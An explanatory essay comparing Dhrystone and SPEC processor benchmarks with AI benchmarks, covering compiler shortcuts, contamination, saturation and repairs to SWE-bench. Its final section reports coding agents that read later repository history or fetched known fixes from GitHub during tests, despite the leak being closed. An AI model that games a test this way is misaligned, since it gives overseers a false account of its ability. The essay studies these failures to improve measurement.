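# Fixed benchmarks and private, replaceable tests: what Dhrystone and SPEC imply for measuring AI capability

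## What a benchmark score measures and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed task or set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare computer systems. Engineers and buyers have compared processors this way for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use benchmarks to compare models. The two fields have had some of the same problems. Dhrystone, a small processor benchmark that Reinhold Weicker published in 1984, became less reliable as compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, began to leave out parts of its work. Weicker and Rick Richardson revised it in 1988. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit founded that year, instead used suites of larger programs. AI testers have since tried repairing benchmarks, making tasks more realistic, keeping tests secret and replacing them. How much they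 can learn from processor benchmarks depends on what each kind of score measures.

### A processor benchmark and an AI test

SPEC's overview of its 2026 processor suite compares a computer benchmark to a surveyor's bench mark, a known reference point for measuring other locations. A computer benchmark is a known set of operations for measuring a machine's performance. One program in the suite plays the board game Othello. It took 37,556 seconds on SPEC's reference machine, a Lenovo server with a chip from 2019, and about 2,956 seconds on another machine. Dividing the first time by the second gives the SPECratio, here 12.70, which means that the second machine did the same work almost thirteen times as fast. The score for a whole suite is the geometric mean of its programs' ratios. The choice of reference machine doesn't affect a comparison between two other machines, because its times cancel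 out.

The correct output is known in advance, and the only reason to check it is to make sure the machine did the work. Without this check, a program that hits an error halfway might appear to finish in half the time.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) defines an AI benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics. The dataset pairs each input with a desired output, and the metric turns the model's successes and failures into a number. Each question or task is called an item. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level math items, with roughly 1,000 reserved for testing. In one item, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. That makes 96 cookies, or six each. A model passes the item if its final answer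 is six, and its score is the percentage of items it passes. Because only the final answer is checked, some solutions pass despite faulty reasoning.

Benchmark scores for both chips and AI models depend partly on the software used with them. SPEC distributes its programs as source code, so a result reflects the compiler as well as the chip. An AI model's score depends, sometimes greatly, on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a test that uses unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry notes forward, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

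### Work that a compiler can leave out

A compiler has to preserve what a program puts out. It does not have to preserve every step on the way there. Consider this loop, written in the language C:

```c
long long total = 0;
for (long long n = 1; n <= 1000000000; n++)
    total = total + n;
/* the program ends without using total */
```

As written, the loop adds up the whole numbers from one to a billion, but the program never uses the total. Its output is the same with or without the loop, so the compiler may delete the loop. Engineers call this dead-code elimination.

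*Optimizing C++ Code*, a 2013 post on Microsoft's developer blog, reports timings for a loop of this kind. The loop took about four seconds with the compiler's optimizations off and finished with no perceptible delay with them on, because the compiler had produced no machine code for it. Printing the sum made the compiler keep the additions, and the optimized version then ran about seven times as fast as the unoptimized one.

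The sevenfold gain is real. The compiler kept the running values in registers, the processor's fastest storage, and added four numbers on each pass instead of one, and other programs can benefit from both techniques. The much larger gain from deleting the loop would rarely carry over, because useful programs contain little dead code. Dead-code elimination is a legitimate optimization, but a benchmark that exists only to keep a processor busy can consist almost entirely of dead code. SPEC's list of common benchmarking mistakes begins with a billion-pass loop, since one compiler could appear a billion times faster than another just by skipping it.

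Dhrystone was vulnerable to this because it is a synthetic benchmark, which Weicker wrote only to imitate the statistics of real programs. *IMD4 Synthetic Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, says optimizing compilers can easily discard 25% of its code. Weicker's *Dhrystone Benchmark* (1988) acknowledged that results could become meaningless if testers did not inspect the machine code. Among other changes, the revised version of Dhrystone prints its main variables at the end.

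### Timing known work and testing for unknown answers

A processor benchmark measures how long a machine takes to run a program, and printing and checking the result helps confirm that the machine did the work. Publishing the test does not by itself spoil it. SPEC can give every licensee the source code, and everyone can know the correct output, but the machine still has to run the program to get a time.

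An AI test usually measures whether a system can find the answer, so a system that already knows the answer can skip the work. For example, a model that has already read that each of the 16 people sharing Beth's cookies gets six can answer "six" without multiplying or dividing. Its answer looks the same as that of a model that did the arithmetic.

A compiler could in principle detect the Othello program and substitute its stored output, but an engineer would have to build that in deliberately. An AI model can pick up the same shortcut without anyone intending it, because developers train models on text collected from across the web.

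A benchmark is contaminated when its test items or their answers are present in a model's training data or in material the model can look up during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen. The text collected for training may include the test files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items and their solutions. Sets of practice questions may contain close imitations. Some developers may also add the items on purpose to raise their scores. Removing exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases and translations carry the same information. As *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, people quickly copy a new benchmark into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, which makes it hard to keep out of later training data.

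A benchmark is compromised when its answers are available for models to learn, but publishing the questions alone can be harmless. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, presents a public test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ended before then cannot have learned a solution. The scorer doesn't need an answer key either, because models must submit proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. The protection against learned solutions will fade as solutions reach the training data of later models. Epoch AI addresses this by dropping the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest.

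Researchers have estimated the effect of contamination by adding test items to a model's training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. The same model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. The gain was uneven. The score rose from 21.7% to 40% on one set of competition mathematics problems but stayed at 77.5% on another. Training on far more clean data raised the average further, to 61.2% with 1.2 million examples, but the contaminated model still scored higher on two of the six benchmarks.

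That comparison mixes the effect of leaked answers with the effect of changing the ordinary training examples. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separated the two using 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and only a private record showed which was right. Singh trained pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) for two models. One adapter in each pair was trained on the records for half the tasks and the other on the records for the remaining half, so every task served as its own control. Accuracy was about 25%, the same as guessing, when the adapter had not been trained on a task's record, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher when it had. The gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks or changed their structure while keeping the logic, though it was at most 5.6 points after the structural changes.

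Those figures can't be used to correct published scores. Singh repeated each record 32 times in training and applied the adapters at scales between 0.28 and 0.44, and other choices would presumably give different numbers. The effect on the same database tasks was also more than three times as large for one model as for the other. The experiment does show that exposure alone can raise a score and that new wording does not reliably remove the advantage.

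### Tuning to the test

A system can also do all the work in a test and still earn a misleading score if its makers have fitted it too closely to that test. SPEC calls the hardware version of this a benchmark special. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* quotes SPEC's definition of the term as a method tuned to a SPEC benchmark so artificially or narrowly that it "does not reasonably apply" to independently written, real-world code. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* describes a case in which SPEC attached a note to more than 2,500 published results because an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of one program in the suite.

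Plenty of fitting to a benchmark is legitimate. Compiler developers study SPEC's programs and improve their products, and scores tend to rise soon after a new suite appears. If the improvement also speeds up other people's programs, the higher score is deserved. But readers can't tell from the score alone whether it does, because the benchmark runs faster either way.

AI developers can tune a model to a test even when none of the test's questions have leaked. They might train it heavily on questions in the test's format and gain points that would vanish if the same problems were presented in another form. Finding no contamination therefore does not rule out tuning, and the two need separate checks.

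### Running out of room

A speed score has no maximum. A machine that halves its run time doubles its SPECratio, however fast it already was. In practice, if a program finishes too quickly, setup may account for most of the measured time, but a longer workload fixes this.

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and errors in the test often make the highest achievable score slightly lower. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contained serious errors, but even a perfect solver might lose marks on those. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, or six of the 48 problems then in the set. OpenAI later reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98%, so even a far better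 model could gain only two more points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is across 60 text-based benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error (SE) of that gap, the amount by which chance alone would typically shift it:

$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

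An index near 1 means the top five models score too closely to rank. Akhtar and colleagues counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is better established than the number that are saturated. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they calculated the standard error as if a test with $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$. For a 1,000-item test on which the top and fifth models score 95% and 93%, their method gives an index of 0.89, which they class as high. Counting all 1,000 items gives 0.03, which is low. In their own check, that change left the ranking of benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92) but kept only 18% of them in the same band. The index also rises when the top models' scores are close together at any level, so it would be raised even if all five scored about 30%.

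If a test is sound, saturation may simply mean that the models near the maximum score have mastered the task. The test has then served its original purpose but can no longer rank those models. Contamination or tuning can produce the same cluster of high scores without mastery. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls SWE-bench Verified the most visible example of a wider problem with contamination and wrong reference answers. OpenAI released this programming test in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026.

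### Four properties of a test

Proposals for better tests tend to conflate four properties that can vary separately: whether the test's maintainers keep its items fixed or replace some or all of them, whether the test is public or private, whether its tasks are synthetic or come from real use, and whether written rules govern how people run it and report the results. Dhrystone and SPEC's processor suites compare as follows.

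| Property | Dhrystone | SPEC's processor suites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or replaced | Fixed; the 1988 revision changed as little as possible | Replaced in successive editions |
| Public or private | Public; available on floppy disk and over the Usenet network | Open to licensees, who receive the source code |
| Synthetic or real | Synthetic | Mostly derived from real applications |
| Governed by rules | "Ground rules", with no body to enforce them | Run and reporting rules, with peer review of results submitted to SPEC |

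Some of these entries were deliberate choices. Weicker saw the need for a larger number of representative programs but did not want to turn Dhrystone into a different benchmark under the same name. SPEC, by contrast, will stop accepting results from its 2017 suite for publication on its website six months after announcing the 2026 suite. SPEC's rules also go further than Weicker's advice on compiler settings and explicitly ban benchmark specials.

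Treating the properties as a single feature leads to mistakes about what each can do. Keeping a test private makes it harder for answers to leak, but it doesn't leave more room for scores to rise. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, although only four of their 60 tests were private, too few to support a firm conclusion.

SPEC used larger and more realistic programs than Dhrystone, had an organisation behind its rules, and replaced old editions with new ones. The companies whose products were tested could still see the source code, so secrecy cannot explain any advantage SPEC had over Dhrystone. Because the three differences were introduced together, simply comparing the two benchmarks cannot show how much each one contributed.

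## Patching a known test: the second version of Dhrystone

Weicker wrote Dhrystone in 1984 to mimic how real systems software uses a programming language. He summarized data on how often programmers used each kind of statement, then wrote a small program with the same proportions. The paper that introduced it, *Dhrystone*, describes 100 statements in the language Ada. Weicker balanced them by type of statement, type of data and location of data, for example in a local variable, which belongs to one procedure, or a global one, which the whole program can use. The program computes nothing useful. It repeats these statements many times, and its score is the number of passes per second.

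That balance made the program hard to check. In *Measurements with the "Dhrystone" Benchmark Program*, a guide he posted on the Usenet discussion network, Weicker (1984) explained that he saw no reasonable way to have the program compute easily checked results without upsetting the mix of statements. He put the expected values in comments instead. Compilers ignore comments, so this did not make them keep the calculations.

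Weicker distributed versions in Ada, Pascal and C, but most testers used Rick Richardson's own C translation. *Dhrystone Benchmark in C, with results for several machines* (Richardson, 1985) gave the mix of statements as 53% assignments, 32% control statements such as "if" and "while", and 15% procedure and function calls. His first results ranged from 297 passes per second on an IBM PC/XT to 1,515 on a VAX 11/780, the minicomputer that later became the industry's standard for comparison. Other Usenet readers added their own scores to the list.

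Richardson's program was missing the line that should have filled one of the two strings it compares. Bugge (1986) pointed out in *Dhrystone in C* that the comparison therefore stopped at the first character instead of the twentieth, which raised scores by about 20%. In an apology reproduced in ibm-1401.info's *What is Dhrystone* (2015), Richardson put the error at 15% on one Intel processor. He corrected the program as version 1.1 and kept separate lists for old and new scores. In *8/14/86 Dhrystone Benchmark Raw DB*, Richardson (1986) announced that he would take no more results from version 1.0.

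The apology also asked testers to turn off any optimizer that did more than tidy up short stretches of machine code, because Dhrystone gave stronger optimizers so many chances to remove work. John Mashey (1987), of the chip maker MIPS Computer Systems, objected to such advice in *Re: Dhrystone and Dhampstone*. He compared it to racing cars with their turbochargers switched off and then reporting the results as their real speeds. Mashey admitted he had an interest in the matter, since MIPS designed its chips for optimizing compilers, but the objection is sound. A buyer who compiles everything with an optimizer learns little from a test run without one. Mashey (1988) reported in *MIPS Performance Brief 3.5, October 1988* that many testers ignored the request and submitted optimized scores, often without labelling them.

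In 1987 Richardson asked Usenet readers how to change Dhrystone so that an optimizer couldn't remove any of it. Killian (1987), who also worked at MIPS, told him in *Re: "Unoptimizing" Dhrystone* to start with Whetstone, the twenty-year-old benchmark that Dhrystone's name puns on. Whetstone reads input, so a compiler can't work out the whole computation in advance. It prints its results, uses every value it computes, and varies its calculations from one pass to the next. It also avoids timing an empty loop, which a compiler might delete. Killian said Dhrystone did none of these things.

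### The changes in version 2

Weicker gave two reasons for a second version of Dhrystone. His C program and Richardson's differed slightly, and testers needed a common one. He also wanted to stop compilers from removing significant statements, as far as he could without changing the program's statistics. He developed the new version with Richardson, with comments from Killian and Mashey. Version 2.0 is dated 3 March 1988. Version 2.1, dated 25 May, corrected minor faults users had found.

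The simplest change was the printout at the end, which shows the actual and expected values of all the variables of "main", the top-level procedure, so a tester can spot a run that went wrong.

But printing protects only the final values, and in the code Weicker distributed, nearly all of these are the same after one pass as after a million. The exception is an array element that goes up by one on each pass and should end at the number of runs plus ten. For the rest, a compiler might notice that a calculation gives the same result every time and do it once, before the loop starts. To prevent this, Weicker added assignments to a branch that never runs:

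```c
if (Enum_Loc == Func_1 (Ch_Index, 'C')) {    /* never true */
    Proc_6 (Ident_1, &Enum_Loc);             /* as in version 1 */
    strcpy (Str_2_Loc, "DHRYSTONE PROGRAM, 3'RD STRING");  /* new */
    Int_2_Loc = Run_Index;                   /* new */
    Int_Glob = Run_Index;                    /* new */
}
```

The program never executes the new lines, but the compiler has to allow for the possibility that it will. Each of them blocks a different shortcut:

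- Early in every pass, the program copies a fixed string into `Str_2_Loc`. If nothing else in the loop could alter that variable, a compiler could make the copy once and move it out of the loop. Weicker knew of a compiler for another language that had done this. The possible arrival of a third string rules it out.
- `Int_2_Loc` starts each pass with the value three. A compiler that could be sure it still held a known value might substitute the number and do the later arithmetic in advance, a technique called value propagation. The second new line prevents this.
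- `Run_Index` is the number of the current pass. Assigning it to `Int_Glob` means that this global variable might differ from one pass to the next, so the compiler can't treat it as a constant.

The protection works only if the compiler cannot determine that the condition is false. `Func_1` is in a different file from `main`, so a compiler that handles one file at a time cannot determine what the function will return. Merging the files or using a whole-program optimizer could remove the protection.

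Weicker also changed some statements that do run. Near the end of each pass, version 1 multiplied two numbers and then divided the product by one of them (`a`, `b` and `c` stand for the program's longer variable names):

```c
/* version 1 */
c = b * a;
b = c / a;

/* version 2 */
b = b * a;
a = b / c;
```

In version 1 the division undoes the multiplication, so an optimizing compiler could keep the old value of `b` and skip the program's only division. Version 2 divides by a third variable, so the two operations no longer cancel. With the values the program reaches at that point, it multiplies three by three and divides the result by seven, which gives one in whole-number arithmetic.

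In `Proc_4`, Weicker changed the destination of an assignment:

```c
Bool_Loc = Bool_Loc | Bool_Glob;     /* version 1 */
Bool_Glob = Bool_Loc | Bool_Glob;    /* version 2 */
```

The local variable `Bool_Loc` disappears when the procedure ends, and nothing used it after this line, so a compiler could drop the assignment as dead code, along with the comparison that supplied its value. The global variable `Bool_Glob` remains after the procedure ends, and other parts of the program may read it.

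`Func_1` copies a character into a local variable, `Ch_1_Loc`, and then into a second, which it compares with another character. A compiler could skip the first copy and assign the character directly to the second variable. Weicker added `Ch_1_Glob = Ch_1_Loc` to a branch that never runs, to give the first copy a use. This is one of the weaker repairs, since a compiler that traces copies can store the original character in the global variable and still eliminate `Ch_1_Loc`.

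`Func_2` needed two edits. It first checked whether a letter lay in a range near the end of the alphabet, starting at W, and then whether it was X. If the first check failed, the second had to fail too, so a compiler could leave it out. In version 2, the second check looks for R. The function also changed a local counter, `Int_Loc`, that nothing read afterwards. Weicker copied it into a global variable in another branch that never runs, so that the compiler couldn't treat the counter as unused.

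The edit to `Func_3` doesn't block any shortcut. Version 2.0 didn't specify what the function should return when its test failed. The test never fails in Dhrystone, but Weicker considered the omission bad programming practice and added the missing branch in 2.1. To compensate, he removed an unused branch from `Proc_3`.

### How much the patch achieved

These edits are small because Weicker decided to keep the order of the statements and, as far as possible, their distribution. The distribution changed in only two ways. `Proc_4` now used a global variable in place of a local one, and the check that controls the main loop became part of the benchmark. Earlier versions had timed an empty loop and subtracted the result, which Weicker said was difficult to do correctly.

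He expected run times to stay the same except with sophisticated optimizing compilers. Scores that Mashey published later in 1988 for two MIPS machines largely bear him out:

| Machine and compiler setting | Version 1.1 (passes per second) | Version 2.1 (passes per second) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M/120-5, no optimization | 18,700 | 19,000 | +2% |
| M/120-5, standard optimization | 25,800 | 23,200 | −10% |
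| M/120-5, highest optimization | 29,200 | 27,000 | −8% |
| M/2000-8, no optimization | 30,700 | 31,300 | +2% |
| M/2000-8, standard optimization | 39,700 | 36,700 | −8% |
| M/2000-8, highest optimization | 45,300 | 42,800 | −6% |

Standard optimization raised the M/120-5's score by 38% on version 1.1 but by only 22% on version 2.1. Some of the remaining gain was surely legitimate, since optimizers speed up ordinary programs too. The unoptimized scores were a little less stable than they appear in the table. When the program included hints to the compiler to keep certain variables in registers, the M/120-5's unoptimized score fell by 5%.

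Weicker acknowledged that compilers might still generate no code for some statements in version 2, and said this was partly unavoidable in a small synthetic benchmark. Version 2 addresses some of the points on Killian's list by printing its results and no longer timing an empty loop. But the only input it reads is the number of passes, and almost every pass repeats the same calculation. Fixing either of these problems properly would have meant changing what the program did.

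### Ground rules without an enforcer

Weicker published ground rules with the new code, including one that testers should compile its files separately, as programmers do with real software. Separate compilation limits the information available to the compiler, which makes it harder to detect that some branches never run. The rule also excludes optimizers that work on the program after its parts have been joined, which Weicker called a borderline case.

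Weicker said testers should not merge procedures, that is, replace a call with a copy of the code it calls. Merging speeds up a program with many short procedures, but it removes calls, which were part of the mix he had taken from real software. He exempted C's string functions because the new C standard allowed compilers to merge them.

The rules allowed every other optimization, as long as the tester disclosed it. Weicker wanted Dhrystone to be "similarly optimizable as normal programs", so he did not try to block techniques that would also help those programs. Testers could even break the first two rules as an experiment if they labelled the result. MIPS did this in the brief that Mashey published. It reported the scores from its highest setting, which merged procedures, in a separate column and described the practice as beyond the spirit of the benchmark.

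Nobody enforced any of this. In *The Trouble with Benchmarks, Revisited* (1992), Barber, the president of a compiler company, described a computer vendor that had run Dhrystone 1.1 through that company's compiler with optimization turned up and procedures merged. The program needed 680 instructions per pass with light optimization and 297 with full optimization and merging. The vendor divided its score by 1,757, a VAX 11/780 score from about 1985, and published the result as "MIPS", or millions of instructions per second. This was common practice because the VAX counted as a one-MIPS machine. But the VAX score came from a much weaker compiler, so the new machine got credit for work that its compiler had removed.

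Barber, who sold compilers and so had little reason to blame optimizers, argued that the fault lay in presenting the combined effect of machine and compiler as the machine's speed. That describes the 1992 case fairly, but it leaves open who would make vendors label their scores correctly. In *Dhrystone Benchmark: History, Analysis, "Scores" and Recommendations* (2002), Weiss noted that Dhrystone still had no standards body, certification or official source for its code. A company could quote a score from version 1.1 without giving the version number. Weiss had a commercial interest in these complaints, having run a laboratory that certified scores for a rival set of benchmarks. The same paper reports, however, that two processor designers, ARM and MIPS Technologies, had followed the rules as Weiss understood them.

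Version 1.1 remained in use long after its replacement appeared. The Performance Database Server's *Dhrystone 2.1 and 1.1 MIPS Results* (Netlib, 1993) no longer recommended version 1 but noted that published MIPS figures often relied on it. It reports that Weicker suggested collecting scores from both versions, because the gap would show how much more a compiler could gain on version 1.1. He also asked the page's maintainer to warn readers that relying on the older figures "can be hazardous to your professional health".

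### The long strings

Weicker did not change the string operations. On every pass, Dhrystone copies a 30-character string and compares it with another that first differs at the twentieth character. He admitted that most comparisons in real programs end sooner.

The strings matter most in C. Ada and Pascal compilers have the length of each string in advance and can generate efficient code. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, and its general copying and comparing functions have to check every byte for it. Weicker (1989), in *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance*, reported that on a VAX 11/785 the string functions took 23% of the run time in C and 10% in Pascal. MIPS had reported 34% for its R3000 processor. The share was higher because better compilers and faster procedure calls had cut the time spent on everything else.

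A large share makes a tempting target. If a fraction $f$ of the run time becomes $k$ times as fast, the score rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

String functions take 34% of the running time on the R3000, so making them four times as fast would multiply its Dhrystone score by 1/(0.66 + 0.34/4), or about 1.34, with no improvement to anything else. The same speed-up would add 21% to the score of the C version on Weicker's VAX and only 8% to that of the Pascal version.

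Some ways of getting that speed-up are reasonable. Many real programs use the string functions, so Weicker thought vendors should write them in assembly language, which gives direct control over the machine's instructions. He also accepted a shortcut for the string copy. The source string is a constant, so the compiler knows its length and can place it at an address that suits the processor, which lets the program copy several bytes at a time.

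The comparison is different because that function receives the addresses of its strings only when the program runs. A compiler that assumes they are suitably placed may produce a program that works for Dhrystone and fails elsewhere. Weicker had read on Usenet that some C compilers offered a "Dhrystone switch" to generate unsafe code of this kind, but he couldn't verify it. Mashey (1996), in *Re: Windows 95*, recalled a compiler from the days of Motorola's 68010 processor whose code ran Dhrystone quickly but crashed if a tester moved a string to a legal but less convenient address.

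The same post describes a safe version of the trick, in a compiler for Intel's i860 processor. The compiler padded the 30-character string to 32 bytes and aligned both the string and its destination in memory. It then replaced the copying routine with four instructions, two that loaded 16 bytes each and two that stored 16 bytes each. Dhrystone scores came out 30 to 40% higher than expected.

Mashey gave no measurements and didn't name the compiler, but the size of the gain is plausible. If string functions took 34% of the time, as on the R3000, they would have had to run roughly three to six times as fast to produce it. Their share may have been different on the i860, and the trick sped up only the copying. Mashey ranked the trick as dubious but not dishonest. It broke nothing and could help any program that copied a constant string, but in most C programs the string isn't known at compile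 time.

Vendors respond to whatever a popular benchmark rewards. *Re: Dhrystone 2.1* (Bays, 1988) quotes a message in which Ehud Reiter argued that benchmarks were mainly useful for helping people design good computers and compilers, because no single number could predict the speed of widely different programs. If so, giving string copying too much weight is a serious fault, because it draws engineering effort towards one operation. Weicker answered complaints about the strings by saying that faster string functions also help real programs. This is a better defence of the assembly-language routines than of the i860 compiler.

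### Whether to keep Dhrystone at all

Weicker agreed with several criticisms of Dhrystone but thought that larger changes would cause more confusion than they were worth. The missing line in version 1.0 shows how such changes could affect scores, which rose by 15 to 20% when the string comparison stopped at the first character. Shortening the strings in version 2 would probably have changed scores by a similar amount, even on machines with simple compilers, and owners of old machines would have had to rerun the test. Without that change, their old results remained roughly usable.

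The repair had already broken the continuity of scores for machines with strong optimizers, because stopping compilers from skipping work lowers the scores of those that were skipping it. Vendors of those machines also had a reason to keep quoting version 1.1, and the shared name made that easier. Weicker could have also shortened the strings and renamed the test, which would have made the break obvious, though vendors could still have kept quoting the old test.

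The more serious objection to Dhrystone was that it didn't behave like real software, despite the statistics Weicker had worked to preserve. Killian had measured about 15 instructions per procedure call in Dhrystone on a VAX. Real programs that made heavy use of calls averaged 50, and none of those measured was below 30. Killian also described a Pascal compiler with two methods for calling procedures. The faster one raised its Dhrystone score by about 70%, from 8,200 to 14,000, but made the compiler itself only 20% faster when applied to its own code. Dhrystone was also small enough to fit easily into a cache, the fast memory close to the processor, so it was a poor test of how a machine would handle larger programs. A patch that kept the same mix of statements couldn't have fixed all these problems.

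Mashey's figures support this. On Dhrystone 1.1, the M/120-5 was 15.6 times as fast as a VAX 11/780. MIPS rated it at only 12 times as fast, based on a private set of larger programs that included the company's own compiler and assembler. The lower figure is more credible because a company has little reason to understate its own product's speed, although outsiders couldn't check the programs behind it.

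Retiring Dhrystone in 1988 would have left testers without a replacement. Killian wanted large real programs but conceded that they were hard to write and to move between machines. A year later Weicker welcomed SPEC's attempt to assemble a standard set. He expected people to use whatever was available until it was ready, and thought Dhrystone was probably still better than MIPS ratings that nobody could reproduce. The patch was worth making as a stopgap because it removed much of the false gain and left most unoptimized scores nearly unchanged.

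That defence grew weaker once larger suites existed. In 1999 Weicker, then a senior figure at SPEC, said that Dhrystone had been useful in its day but was too short for modern processors and didn't stress their memory. Weiss later heard him ask why anyone was still using it. Vendors were still quoting it in 2002, when Weiss compared a 64-bit MIPS processor with a 32-bit ARM one. Version 2.1, unchanged since 1988, gave the two processors scores of 1.37 and 1.35 per megahertz.

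## Repairing public AI tests

Weicker kept Dhrystone and tried to fix its known faults. AI testers have done much the same with SWE-bench, a public test that asks a model to fix real software bugs. They have corrected items that mark good answers as wrong, removed answers that a model can look up during the test, and closed loopholes that let a model pass without doing the task. All three repairs helped, but none could undo the effect of answers that models had already learned in training.

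### Building and scoring an item

Many open-source projects keep their code publicly on the website GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into test items. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether its code works. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only those pull requests where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. This left 2,294 items.

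The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The scorer then runs the tests that the original fix turned from failing to passing, plus others (typically about 50) that passed both before and after it. The edited code has to pass all of them for the model to get credit for the item. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

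The scorer runs tests on the code instead of comparing it with a reference answer, so a fix can differ completely from the original and still pass. But programmers wrote those tests to check their own work, and they had no reason to make them fair to someone who had read only the bug report.

### Correcting wrong answers

An unfair test in SWE-bench marks correct solutions as wrong, just as a mistake in a mathematics test's answer key does. One item concerns a library that ignores a setting called `copy`. The original programmer added a warning that the setting no longer did anything, and the test checks for the warning's exact wording. The bug report doesn't mention a warning, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

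OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such items. Working with the benchmark's creators, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's items. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI excluded an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or if it had another major problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI excluded 68.3%, leaving about 540. It chose 500 of these for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could.

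GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase could have come from a shift towards easier items, so OpenAI also compared scores within bands of similar difficulty. Scores rose within those bands too, as expected if the review had removed impossible items and not just hard ones.

The review probably also threw out many usable items, as OpenAI acknowledged. If GPT-4o could pass 33.2% of all the surviving items, those items account for only 10.5 of its original 16 points. By this rough estimate, it got the rest by passing about 8% of the rejected items, so not all of them were impossible.

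The reviewers mainly checked whether the tests rejected good fixes. They could mention tests that accepted bad fixes only as an additional comment. The evaluation group METR (2026) later paid project maintainers to review fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. Some of those fixes may have been correct, since a maintainer may turn down working code because of its style, but a pass is still weaker evidence of useful work than it seems.

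Some unfair items also survived the review. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 items that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid and from this estimated that 5–10% of the whole test was faulty.

OpenAI later found more. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 items:

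| Fault | Share of audited items | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one item with overly narrow tests, the tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In an item with overly broad tests, the original pull request fixed three bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

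The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of the test, even if the other 362 items have no faults. This mattered less in 2024, when GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the items. By the time of the audit, the leading system scored 80.9%. It failed about 95 items, and faulty tests could explain most of those failures. A model that solved every sound item and none of the 82 would have scored 83.6%.

Both audits started with items that models had failed. This is an efficient way to find unfair tests, and it gets easier as models improve, because a smaller share of their failures comes from lack of skill. But it can't find tests that accept wrong fixes, because those items are scored as successes.

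OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type. It withdrew that advice after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to the use of tasks from real software projects. Such tasks evidently need at least as much checking as invented ones.

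### Removing answers that a model can look up

Every SWE-bench item is a bug that someone has already fixed. For a time, some items contained the fix. Each item came with the repository's version history, a record of past changes to the code, and in those items the history continued past the date of the bug report.

Jimenez and colleagues had considered a related risk in 2023. They found little difference between most models' scores on older and newer items, and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing a later version of the code. But no model in that comparison scored above 5%, so there was little room for a difference. Those models also wrote their fixes without exploring the repository themselves. Later systems were agents that could run commands and read files over many steps. CAISI's *Background*, part of a 2025 series from the US government's Center for AI Standards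 and Innovation, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified found agents getting information about later code from the version history.

This leak is easy to close. Before starting a *SWE-bench Verified* test, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue. It also blocks network access, because the same fixes are on GitHub. Either step alone may not be enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of similar tasks used for training, in which the model fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions even after the developers had removed the later history.

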